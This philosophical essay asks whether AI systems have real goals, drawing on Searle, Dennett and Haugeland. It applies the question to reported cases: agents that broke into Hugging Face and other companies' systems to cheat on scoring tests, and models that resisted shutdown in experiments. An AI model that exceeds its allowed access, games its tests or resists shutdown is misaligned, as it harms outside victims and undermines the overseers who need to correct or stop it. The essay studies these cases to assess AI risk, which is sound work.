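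A critic could reply that operators can't write a sentence for every instrumental goal they want to rule out. The break-in gives this reply some support. The agents' instructions limited them to a single weakness in a single program, and some of them recognised this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But we don't know what would have happened if the prompt had ranked staying off other people's systems above passing the test.

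Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts this shows that future systems will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The maths test involved no significant harm, it was a single study of one task, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He also cites DeepMind's result as evidence that clearer instructions can remove the problem. These are good reasons to be cautious about that conclusion, but a future system that resisted only when its instructions were unclear could still be dangerous if people often gave unclear ones.

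### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the whole field is too quick to attribute motives to AI models. It compares the field with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers were thrilled. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented all of his trainers' exchanges with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

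Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Many of the studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions or have no criterion for what would count as evidence against scheming. For example, one study of chess-playing models defined "hack" to include moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic language, such as "pretending", which one paper used 137 times. They say that a model can play many roles, and that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what he wants or how he behaves off stage.

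They apply this to an early version of the shutdown test. A model instructed both to answer as many problems as possible and to shut down may vacillate between the two. A model instructed to recommend dessert A might vacillate in the same way if it also learns that dessert B is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

The example is helpful, but vacillation doesn't explain much of Palisade's data. We can predict which way a model will go from the goal of finishing the task, but not from vacillation. A model that resists in 90 per cent of trials isn't vacillating. If a model recommended dessert B nine times out of ten, we would want to know why, even if the answer didn't matter much. An operator who needs to switch a system off has more reason to want to know why it resists.

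Summerfield and colleagues treat the intentional stance mainly as a bias toward seeing beliefs and desires in anything that acts a little like a person. Dennett treats it as a strategy that can succeed or fail, and we often need control conditions to find out which. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, for example, showed one attribution failing and another succeeding.

Some of the criticism also doesn't apply to the break-in. Nobody wrote a story that invited the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company. Models' tendency to follow instructions doesn't seem to explain the break-in either, unless we count instructions from other agents, and only 25 of the 100 joiners were tagged for these.

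But the warning about over-interpretation applies to the investigation too. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all of the about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which is similar to what Nim's trainers did. They discuss this problem and say they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

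There was also no control group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began soon joined the attack, but agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. The transcripts don't include the many thousands of agents that never found the board, so we can't say how many of them would have joined.

### Putting the five questions to the break-in

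The agents corrected deviations by trying another approach when Hugging Face's defences blocked one. At least sometimes, they also chose new means based on the results they predicted. One agent weighed a 5 per cent benefit against a 20 per cent risk in words, much as the planning torpedo compares distances. Others joined with only a vague hope of finding something useful.

It is harder to say how broad the agents' goal was. They sought resources that nobody had given them, including credentials and computing power outside OpenAI, but everything they did could have been for the sake of test scores. Which outcomes a goal ranks is a separate matter from where a system looks for the means to achieve it. These agents may have had a goal almost as narrow as the chess program's, but they could reach the internet, and their search for a passing score took them onto another company's servers. A goal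 that lasts only as long as the task can therefore still cause serious harm.

The agents showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running for its own sake. Some accepted what one message called "permadeath" so that the others could learn from the result. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that survival matters less to software that exists in many copies, as long as something else carries on with the goal.

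As far as the investigation shows, nobody tested whether the agents' goal would persist by giving them a new task during the attack, or by telling them to stop and waiting to see if they would. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to come back or told the others that it was gone. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people, though the AI systems that searched the transcripts may have missed something. A group planning to take over would presumably have thought more about the people who could switch it off.

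Attributing to the agents the goal of passing the test helps predict their behaviour in new conditions, but only to a degree. We would expect agents with that goal to attack other organisations that seemed to hold useful information, and Axios reports that they did get into other companies' systems. We would also expect them to use any method that worked. But when one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, even though the agents around them were hacking.

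None of this shows what the agents would do without a test to pass. Agents can influence their successors without having lasting goals, because later agents can find what they leave behind. After 13 July, for example, a later group found the message board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. To check for a lasting goal, researchers could give the same model an unrelated task, leave it a way to keep investigating the scorer, and see whether it did. Outsiders can't currently do this. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

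## Searle's review of Superintelligence and machines without motives

The philosopher John Searle held that computers don't want anything, so on his view the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted neither the scorer nor the solutions. He applied this view to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his review "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014. Samuel had told Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no will, and Searle had a theory of why. Searle concluded that superintelligent computers rising up by themselves are "not a real danger".

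### What a pocket calculator does

Suppose someone adds 2 and 2 in her head and then checks the answer on a pocket calculator. Searle's theory treats the following differently:

- Her thought that the answer is 4 has *original* intentionality, like a shopper's desire for milk.
- The "4" on the display has *derived* intentionality, like the word "milk" on a shopping list.
- If she says that the calculator "knows" how to add, she attributes *as-if* intentionality to it. For Searle this is a metaphor, and nothing in the calculator makes it literally true.

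Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives other examples of the metaphor, such as a door that "knows" when to open because it has a photoelectric cell. He thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. He says a computer's understanding is zero, rather than partial like his understanding of German.

Searle also distinguishes *observer-independent* features of the world, which exist regardless of what anyone thinks, from *observer-relative* ones, which depend on people's attitudes. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first and money and marriage as examples of the second. In his review of Bostrom, Searle says that a person's adding 2 and 2 is observer-independent. A calculator's changes of electronic state are observer-independent too, but they count as addition only because conscious people can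 interpret them that way.

The New Savanna blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes this passage and dismisses it as something like a semantic quibble, since it would hardly matter what we called a machine that was already arguing with us about its own intelligence. But Searle had given a more detailed argument in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As Preston explains it in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, the argument starts from Alan Turing's definition of machine computation in terms of 0s and 1s. Anyone who opens up a computer will find voltages but no 0s or 1s, so people have to decide which voltages count as which. Searle infers that computation, unlike mass, is not a physical feature of the machine.

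A simple circuit shows what he means. Suppose its output voltage is high if both its inputs are high, and low otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| high, low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| low, high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| low, low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

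With the first labelling, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only if both inputs are. With the other, it computes "or", because the output is 1 if either input is. Nothing in the circuit makes one labelling correct. But suppose the output wire runs to a lock that opens when the voltage is high. The lock opens if both inputs are high, however we label the voltages and even if we don't label them at all. Searle's argument is about what the circuit computes, so it doesn't apply to when the lock opens.

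Preston thinks that Searle is right about the labelling but that "observer-relative" is a misleading name for the result. A device computes something only if someone once assigned 0s and 1s to its states, just as a piece of paper is currency only if a central bank once gave it that status. After that, watching the device or having an opinion about it doesn't change what it computes, so there can be an objective answer to what it computes. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed together with Bostrom's, made the related point in a letter to The New York Review of Books that whether something is food depends on the organism as well as the substance, but isn't a matter of choice, because sand is never food.

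### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, Searle tries to show that no program can produce original intentionality by itself. He imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which he doesn't know are questions about a story. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. Some critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room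 Argument* separates his narrow conclusion, that programming a computer could make it seem to understand language but could not produce real understanding, from the broader one that human minds are not computer-like systems.

### The argument against Bostrom

Searle's argument in the review comes to something like this:

1. Running a program doesn't make a machine conscious.
2. Without consciousness, a machine can't have real motives.
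3. A superintelligent computer would therefore have no real motives.
4. Computers will rise up and kill people by themselves only if they have real motives for doing so.
5. Computers rising up and killing people by themselves is therefore not a real danger.

Searle doesn't state step 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He comes closest when he says that if we are worried about a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, the malicious motivation has to be real. This is true if malice is what worries us, but the paperclip maximizer locks the door without malice.

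Whether step 4 is plausible depends on what "rise up" means. If only a creature with real motives can rise up, the step is true by definition, but then the conclusion rules out only an uprising in that sense, and people could still die in some other kind of catastrophe. Searle similarly holds that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing or of anything else, but Kasparov still lost the match.

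If "rise up" instead means that machines take resources and kill people without being told to, then step 4 is a claim about how machines behave. That claim needs evidence, which an argument about what the machines' states mean doesn't provide.

Searle finds it easy to imagine that a conscious person might program robots to kill every human in sight, and he contrasts this with computers that set out to destroy us because of their own desires. This contrast leaves out machines like Wiener's bottle factory and the paperclip maximizer, which nobody programmed to do harm. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes Searle to be saying that computers, like fire, are dangerous only if people misuse them. If giving a powerful machine a badly chosen goal counts as misuse, then "misuse" covers most of what worries Bostrom, and Searle's conclusion is no longer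 reassuring.

### Machines that behave as if they had motives

In the same passage, Searle grants that we design computers "to behave as if they had certain sorts of psychology". This seems to concede what the risk arguments need. If a machine behaves as if it wanted paperclips, and as if it believed that people were about to switch it off, we should expect it to behave as if it wanted to stop them.

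Someone could defend step 4 by arguing that a machine without consciousness couldn't plan well enough to outwit people, because it wouldn't understand what it was doing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the review, accepts that we can't rule it out. But Searle can't easily use it, because his Chinese room argument works only if a system that understands nothing can give perfect answers. If a lack of understanding always led to worse answers, people outside the room could tell that he didn't know Chinese, and the example would fail. He also says in the review that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious.

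Searle gives the same answer to critics who suggest putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. He imagines taking the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms and legs, though he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program. He never suggests that it would move less effectively.

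Another defence would be that a machine's as-if motives go only as far as its designers planned. A calculator, for example, behaves as if it wanted to add correctly, but never as if it wanted more batteries. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a counterexample from chess in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*. A program that learns by playing against itself, as Samuel's did, may come to put both rooks on the c-file when the pawns are in a certain arrangement, although no programmer told it to. To avoid arguing about words, Häggström calls this tendency a "z-desire", after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. The program's opponent has to deal with the rooks whether the program has a desire or only a z-desire to put them there.

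Häggström then asks why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way. This succeeds as a reply to Searle, because a lack of consciousness wouldn't prevent the machine from forming such a z-desire. But the chess example shows only that a program can find new means within its game.

Häggström's other example doesn't have this limitation. He says Searle has admitted that the Chinese room argument doesn't rule out a program on a silicon chip that duplicates the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. People can form new desires, and a few might even come to want humanity dead, so a perfect duplicate could form the corresponding z-desire. This shows that an as-if motive for mass killing is possible in a computer, though not that it is likely.

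### Replies from Bostrom, Russell and Hibbard

Bostrom had already dealt with the objection in the book. As MIRI points out, he defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote, he adds that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, and notes that Searle disagrees, but says the matter "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage.

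The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, who had argued that AI would not be malevolent. In the passage that MIRI quotes, Russell says that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. By "quality" he means how well the results score on a function that people presumably chose. If that function depends on only some of the things the machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes.

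For example, suppose a machine divides 100 units of electricity between a paperclip factory and a town, and each unit makes 10 paperclips. If the factory gets *x* units, the town gets 100 − *x*. The machine chooses the split that maximizes its score, 10*x*, so *x* is 100 and the town gets nothing. This happens because the town's supply isn't in the formula, not because the machine dislikes the town. We can work out this outcome without asking whether the formula means anything to the machine.

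MIRI adds a real case of software doing harm that nobody intended. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. This is good evidence that software without motives can do great harm faster than people react, as Wiener feared, but not that such software would resist being switched off.

The shortest reply to the review is *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014). He thinks Searle is mistaken, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Self-driving cars can already hurt people, and Hibbard expects much greater danger from computers that run the whole world economy and are everyone's constant companions. Many of the problems he lists require no malice. For instance, a machine that works for people's approval could change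 the people instead of serving them better, much as the paperclip maximizer might tamper with its counter. Hibbard also mentions Omohundro's drives, and worries that people competing with one another will be careless about these dangers.

Hibbard's case relies partly on Searle's remark in the review that if a machine doesn't have the right inner processes, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Searle is discussing how to build an artificial brain, though the remark sounds absurd out of context. An artificial heart has to pump blood, he says, whereas a computer model of a heart only simulates pumping. Likewise, he argues, an artificial brain would have to produce consciousness and not just simulate it. If the aim is to make a mind, behaviour may indeed be irrelevant.

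O'Gorman objects to the heart example because an artificial heart duplicates a real one only in some respects. It can pump but may not skip a beat in a moment of terror. So when we ask whether a machine has the causal powers of the real thing, we have to say which powers matter. Pumping is what matters to a patient, while someone worried about takeover cares about the power to obtain money, computers and weapons and to keep people away from the off switch. Although a simulated heart moves no blood, a computer that simulates a banker's decision does move real money if it is connected to the bank.

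### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett had already attacked the idea of original intentionality in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. One of his examples is the device that checks coins in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, which we can describe as meaning "this is a US quarter". If a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, we say that the device has made a mistake.

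Dennett then moves the device to Panama. Vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise selects the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, Q comes to mean "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. If the device had reached Panama by accident, and nobody had yet chosen it for anything, Dennett thinks its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing.

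Searle could accept all of this as a clear case of derived intentionality, but he and Dennett disagree about people. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who lives among horses and then travels to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, we could say that he wrongly believes it is a horse or that he rightly believes it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones like the coin device, and that if two interpretations fit him and his surroundings equally well, there is no further fact to discover.

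Whoever is right about Jones, a thief can use metal discs to get a drink from the device in either country without knowing what Q means.

### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other example is closer to the risk arguments, although he wasn't writing about AI risk. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter would be vulnerable, since someone might build a motorway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. Because you will be unconscious, the robot will have to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots for fuel, or work out whether an alliance with them would be worth the risk.

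The robot will derive subsidiary goals from its ultimate goal of preserving you, and some of these may take it a century to achieve. Some may also be bad for you, despite your best efforts. Dennett imagines another robot persuading yours to give up its mission for another purpose. A robot that guarded its goal as Bostrom predicts would refuse. Dennett's robot is less single-minded than the paperclip maximizer, but that might not make you any safer.

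If the robot had only derived intentionality, its purposes would have come from you. But once it pursues something you never wanted, that purpose can't have come from you. Searle could say that it came from the other robot's owner, or that the robot is only behaving as if it had a purpose, but in either case your capsule may run out of power.

Dennett then applies the same reasoning to us. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, animals are "survival machines" that carry their genes into the future, much as the robot carries its sleeper. If the robot's intentionality is only derived because its design serves someone else's interests, Dennett argues, then so is ours. Our interests can also diverge from those of our genes. He admits that genes are stupid and that natural selection foresees and represents nothing. He accepts that human meaning therefore ultimately comes from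 a process that doesn't mean anything, and concludes that nobody has original intentionality. He counts Haugeland as an ally, although Haugeland instead requires a thinker to care about something.

### Searle's answer

Searle's 1980 paper contains much of an answer. He says that a man-made machine could obviously think if it duplicated the causal powers of the brain, but that running a program isn't enough to duplicate them. So he can agree that natural selection designed us while denying that our intentionality is derived. Evolution explains how we came to have brains with these powers, but a hungry person's desire for food doesn't depend on a gene interpreting it as a desire.

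He also argues that the difference between things with minds and things without them can't depend on the observer. Otherwise, anyone who liked could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that denies these facts is false. Dennett quotes Searle's 1982 remark that Dennett "believes that nothing literally has any intrinsic intentional mental states". Dennett accepts this as a fair description of his view, while Searle evidently regards it as a reason to reject Dennett's theory.

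Searle's answer seems good against the argument from our genes, but it doesn't deal with the case of Jones. He says the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, but he doesn't say what these powers are, so we can't tell how they would make Jones's thought be about a horse rather than a schmorse.

The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested a compromise. He shared Searle's view of 1980s computers, but he told Dennett that an artifact might acquire original intentionality by learning from its environment, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. If Dretske was right, it is an open question whether neural networks have original intentionality, because they acquire nearly all their abilities through training. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher who sided with Searle about artifacts, objected that Dretske's proposal would require a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring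 its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken, but nothing marks the end of the first period. The objection may be even harder to answer for a system whose developers keep retraining it.

The risk arguments don't depend on resolving this dispute. If Dennett is right, people have seized power many times with only derived intentionality, so seizing power doesn't require original intentionality.

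### What the risk arguments lose and keep

Suppose that Searle is right about everything except step 4. The risk arguments would then lose the following:

- *Motives as the true explanation.* Carlsmith's premises say that systems will seek power because of problems with their objectives. For Searle, nothing in a computer is literally an objective. Graham White, a computer scientist at Queen Mary, University of London, quotes him as saying in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the medium that runs it. The real cause would therefore be a physical state that engineers interpret as an objective. They could still change that state and see whether the machine stopped seeking power, but "it wanted power" would only be shorthand for what they found.
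- *Blame.* A machine that killed people would not have wronged them, any more than a falling tree would. Only the people who built it, sold it or put it to work could be responsible.
- *The machine's own interests.* If nothing matters to a machine, switching it off doesn't harm it. MIRI makes a similar distinction about bears. Whether they are conscious affects how we ought to treat them, but not obviously what we should do to stay safe around them. Losing the machine's interests would, if anything, make it easier to justify shutting it down.

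Every prediction that an as-if goal supports would still follow from the arguments. The paperclip maximizer would still lock the door, and the agents of July 2026 would still have attacked Hugging Face. An investigator would still look for the same evidence to find out whether those agents would open the solutions or the scorer's code.

Searle does give us a reason to be careful about which predictions an as-if goal supports. He says we attribute mental states to a dog partly because we can't make sense of its behaviour otherwise, and partly because it has eyes, a nose and skin like ours. This likeness lets us infer much that we haven't observed, so we can expect a dog that growls when someone approaches its food to feel pain and to remember who kicked it. If an AI agent guards a stolen password, we have some reason to expect it to use the password, but none to expect it to resent the person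 who takes the password away.

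## Haugeland's claim that computers do not care

The philosopher John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derived intentionality, thought that computers lack original intentionality because they don't care about anything, rather than because they lack consciousness or the causal powers of a brain. In 1979, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Even if Searle is right, a machine without consciousness might outwit everyone, but one that doesn't care whether it gets things right might plan badly and so be less dangerous than the risk arguments suppose.

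### The wet raincoat

Haugeland's remark comes from his essay "Understanding Natural Language", which Lemelin (2025) reinterprets in *Haugeland's understanding*. One of the essay's examples is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but we know it is the raincoat because we know why people put wet coats in bathtubs. Understanding other passages requires grasping the whole situation, as when a casual remark in a detective story turns out to be a clue.

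Haugeland thought that readers need more than knowledge about coats or plots, because some stories make sense only to someone whose own self-image can suffer. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, mentions his example of an incident that a translator could put into German only by understanding why it was embarrassing. Haugeland concludes that only a being that cares about who it is can read.

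Computers have become much better at the other parts of reading since then. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly identified the raincoat as the wet thing. Researchers who used to run the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of common sense, now concede that language models have overcome it. Lemelin accepts that current models appear to meet every condition in the essay except caring.

He still denies that they understand anything. On his reading, caring transforms a person's other abilities rather than being added to abilities that people and machines share, so a person's reading and a model's processing of text differ in kind even when they lead to the same answers. This may be true, but it doesn't help us predict what a model will do. If a model that doesn't care can give the same answers as a reader who does, we can't infer from its not caring that it will fail at a task.

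### Wine from coal tar

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) distinguishes two ways to argue that a computer could never really think. The *hollow shell* strategy is to argue that however well the machine behaves, it lacks some essential ingredient, such as consciousness. The *poor substitute* strategy is to argue that the machine won't behave that well in the first place. He compares them to claiming that a drink made from coal tar wouldn't be wine whatever it tasted like, or that nobody could make it taste like wine.

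Searle's argument is a hollow shell argument, since his man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers, and on Lemelin's reading, so is Haugeland's. But Haugeland thought the poor substitute strategy was much more likely to succeed. He found it hard to see how a robot that always acted intelligently could lack original intentionality. Whereas a book does nothing with what is written in it, a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and change them when it met contrary evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own.

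Haugeland also suggests treating caring as an empirical matter, by asking whether a system acts as if it cared and, if it doesn't, whether its failures have a pattern. In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, he predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared certain human characteristics, which he called "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that a system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that it might simulate them without being ego-involved itself. If so, the substitute for caring might not be a poor one.

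### How a thought can be about a bishop

In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), Haugeland sorted theories of original intentionality by where they locate it, for example in inner representations, in patterns of behaviour or in the norms of a community. He was drawn to the last idea but came to think it wasn't enough. According to an editor's note in Haugeland's *Dasein Disclosed* (2013), he later held that at least some people must take responsibility for keeping a community's shared understanding of things accountable to the things themselves.

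He developed this view in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) and later essays. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he says that asking how anything can be about anything is equivalent to asking how we can be right or wrong about things, where the things themselves determine whether we are right.

Chess is one of his main examples. Suppose a woman in a café is writing down the moves of a game at another table. She thinks she sees a bishop go from a light square to a dark one, which no bishop can legally do. The account then works roughly like this:

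1. *She can be wrong.* Whether her record is correct depends on what happened on the board, not on what she believes or what other people would accept.
2. *Standards rule some results out.* The players could use a bottle cap as a bishop, so what makes it a bishop is its role under the rules. She needs one skill to see where the pieces are and another to tell whether what she sees is possible in chess.
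3. *The two skills can conflict.* Her eyes tell her that the bishop changed colour, and her knowledge of chess tells her that it couldn't have.
4. *She insists on resolving the conflict.* She looks again, and perhaps finds that the piece was a knight or that a player has cheated.
5. *She is prepared to give something up.* If such moves keep happening, she may decide that she can't see well enough from her table, or that the players aren't playing chess.

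If she had just written down the impossible move and carried on, the word "bishop" in her notes would be little more than a label for a shape. According to a Philosophy Forum discussion of Haugeland's essay "Pattern and Being", perception of an object is objective in Haugeland's sense only if the observer is committed to the standards for objects of that kind. The observer can then tell from a breach of those standards that she has misperceived something.

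Haugeland says that science has a similar structure. It combines careful experiments with laws that rule out some conceivable results. Suppose a chemist weighs a sealed flask before and after a reaction and gets 100 grams and then 103. The law of conservation of mass rules this out, so she checks the scale and the seal. Haugeland calls this kind of checking ordinary responsibility, and he thinks it drives most research. Sometimes, though, scientists cannot resolve the conflict however they try, and then they have to face the possibility of giving up the law or even the whole theory. He thinks that original intentionality of the human sort requires that some people be capable of this second, deeper kind of responsibility, at least sometimes.

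If we decide what counts as a bishop and treat anything that doesn't fit as a mistake, our thoughts may seem to answer only to our own conventions. The second kind of skill also helps with this worry, but *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that Haugeland doesn't fully escape it, because he doesn't treat the two kinds of skill as equals. He can reply that a scientist may have to abandon the standards themselves. The reply works better for chemistry than for chess, where nobody could discover that bishops had moved like knights all along.

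Haugeland's requirement is about what a thinker does with its mistakes, so it leaves open whether a language model's words have meanings. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that they can have meanings even if the model has no mental states about anything, because what words mean depends on a language that already exists. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees, arguing that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, including ones the speaker couldn't put into words. If Grindrod is right, a model could produce meaningful sentences about a chess game and still not care that one of them describes an impossible move.

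### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he contrasts *judgment* with *reckoning*. In a talk called *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the kind of calculative rationality that computers excel at. Judgment is deliberation that is fair and open-minded but also committed to the world. In a passage from the book that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Smith writes that for a system to register an object as an object, there must be right and wrong for the system, and the difference "must matter, to it".

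He also thinks we tend to assume too much about what a system starts with. Early AI researchers gave their programs a world already divided into objects with properties. For Smith, dividing up the world is one of the main achievements of intelligence. Mitchell thinks this applies to language models as well, since they learn from text written by people who have already divided up the world.

Smith predicted that neither deep learning nor any approach then proposed would lead to genuine intelligence. Mitchell writes that machines have since won gold medals in mathematics competitions and produced complex code by reckoning, but she believes he is still right about judgment. This prediction is hard to test. If we classify whatever machines come to do as reckoning, the prediction can't fail, but it also doesn't rule out anything machines might do. To test it, we would need to name in advance a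 task that we expect to require judgment.

Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden's remark that "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." This could mean that robots have no motive to take over, which is Searle's argument again, but the paperclip maximizer couldn't care less about people, which is part of what makes it dangerous. Or it could mean that a robot that doesn't care about anything wouldn't be good enough at getting things right to carry out a takeover. The second argument is more interesting because it makes a claim about behaviour.

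Smith didn't conclude that AI is safe. He was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that called for genuine judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less than judgment from one another.

### Would a machine that doesn't care plan badly?

Carlsmith's first premise requires systems that make and execute plans using fairly accurate models of the world, and a takeover would require them to do this in unfamiliar conditions. Someone could use Haugeland's account to argue that they couldn't. Any long plan in a new situation will produce results that are impossible according to the planner's model. A system that doesn't care about being right will ignore some of these results, its model will become less and less accurate, and eventually the plan will fail.

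The obvious reply is that a planner has an instrumental reason to be right. Suppose the paperclip maximizer's records show five tonnes of wire in a store that holds only three. If acting on the false record would cost it 100,000 paperclips, and a recount would take enough time to make 1,000, it will do the recount. In general, it checks a result if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *L* is what the mistake would cost and *c* is the cost of checking. If it later switches to a different store and the old record no longer affects production, *L* is zero and it leaves the mistake alone. A conscientious bookkeeper might correct the record anyway. But the machine's plan needs accurate records only where they affect the number of paperclips, and in those cases the machine has a reason to check them.

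Haugeland's defender can reasonably reply that the machine has to estimate *L* using the same model that the impossible result has just called into question. The chemist's extra 3 grams may come from a leaky seal, or they may be the first sign that her theory is wrong. If she cares about getting it right, she will investigate without first working out what the answer is worth. A machine that estimates *L* at nearly zero will move on, and much later its plan may fail because it depends on the part of the theory that was wrong.

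This gives some reason to expect purely instrumental checking to work less well in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that the checking would work badly enough to prevent a takeover. Developers might also train a system to investigate anomalies habitually, without calculating whether each one is worth investigating. Even if the machine's plan eventually failed, the machine could do a great deal of harm first.

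### What AI agents do about their mistakes

A long time horizon may reflect fewer mistakes or better recovery from them. Suppose a model fails in 0.07 per cent of the minutes that a task would take a person, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of those minutes, it must repair about 93 per cent of its mistakes. If it makes a mistake in only 0.07 per cent of them, it need not repair any. The horizon is the same in both cases, but only the first is evidence that the model can recover from mistakes.

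The agents that broke into Hugging Face provide more direct evidence, though from a single incident. Many of those with impossible tasks became confident that there was no legitimate solution, instead of trying for ever like the digger wasp with its cricket. In Haugeland's terms, they gave up an assumption that conflicted with their results.

They were also not indifferent to whether they had understood the scorer correctly, since they apparently attacked mainly to find out. This case is poor support for the argument that AI agents are harmless because they don't bother to check things.

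However, GPT-5.6 Sol was less careful when it read the transcripts for the investigators. This may be because a mistake about the scorer could have kept the agents from passing, whereas a mistaken summary did not interfere with anything the model was trying to achieve as a reader. We would expect this from instrumental checking, but reading a very long transcript critically may also just be difficult.

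### Trained checking and commitment

Haugeland would probably say that none of this amounts to commitment. In the 2006 interview, he says that people can choose whether to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He calls the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile". He is confident that computational machines can't take responsibility the way people can.

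His own 1981 essay gives a reason to doubt this argument. He points out that a single physical object can be several different machines at once, depending on the level at which we describe it. For example, a chess computer can follow its internal rules perfectly and still make many mistakes at chess. Similarly, a language model can refuse an instruction, as Grok 4 did in the shutdown tests, while the chips that run it carry out every operation exactly. Such a refusal may have nothing to do with conscience, but the absence of choice at a lower level doesn't rule out responsibility at a higher one. If it did, people couldn't be responsible for anything either, because their neurons obey the laws of chemistry.

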